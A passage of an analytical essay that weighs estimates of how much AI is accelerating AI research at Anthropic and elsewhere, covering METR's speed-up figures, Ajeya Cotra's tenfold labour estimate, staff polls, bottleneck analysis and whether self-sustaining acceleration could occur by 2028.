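Anthropic's documents for earlier models gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and then about 1.7, and METR's report gives 1.9. These are successive estimates of much the same period, made with more models and more data, so they show people revising an estimate upwards rather than the speed-up itself rising month by month.

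Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Suppose half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in training computation. To double the total while computation grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast.

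Informal polls at Anthropic give a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who use the most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's answer depends heavily on her starting figure. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the figure that includes other companies' models, the same steps give 1.8² = 3.2 times the labour before allowing for harder ideas. Polls of this kind have also been misleading before.

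A tenfold gain in labour would be an enormous effect for AI to have had so soon, and her "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, that gain only doubles the pace of progress, because chips are scarce and the problems keep getting harder. AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires productivity to rise by 15% with each point on the capabilities index, which would double it about every five points. At the September estimate of 9%, it doubles about every eight. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain with the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If fewer than five points separate those models, the staff's answers would put the feedback above the threshold. If more than eight points separate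 them, the feedback would be no stronger than the September estimate. This comparison is only as reliable as the polls.

METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones. This is stronger evidence than merely noting that nothing forbids acceleration, because the team examined data on chips, algorithms and experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details, it says it isn't confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The estimate that feedback is still too weak is also connected to METR, since Cunningham works there and METR helped fund his paper. The two groups have overlapping staff but reached conclusions that differ in tone, which at least suggests that neither was following an official METR position.

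Other companies have said less. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", by which he meant researchers and models working together. The same blog reports that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for self-improvement on 17 November. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, while a higher level, "Critical", covered fully automated research. So even if the report is accurate and the definitions haven't changed, the rating supports only the claim that AI assists researchers.

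A reader should suspend judgement on whether self-sustaining acceleration will happen by March 2028. In the only published calculation for current systems, the feedback is well below the required strength. Newer evidence suggests that it has grown since, but outsiders can't determine by how much. There are good reasons to expect bottlenecks, though some investigators have looked for them and found none nearby. Anyone who claims to know whether the acceleration will happen by then is relying on redacted evidence or a guess about r.

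Good's version requires much more, because for machines to leave human intelligence far behind in an explosion, feedback has to stay above the threshold for many rounds, even as easy discoveries run out and chips and electricity become scarce. Evidence from one year at one company can't show that this would happen. It is reasonable not to believe in unlimited acceleration, since every bottleneck would have to be overcome in turn. But this is little reassurance. A burst that lasted only a few rounds could still produce systems far more capable than those of 2026.

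Better data would help more than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of figures that companies could measure and safely share: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. McCandlish says Anthropic will soon release an analysis of its pace. If that analysis includes these figures for several successive models, outsiders can estimate the feedback themselves.
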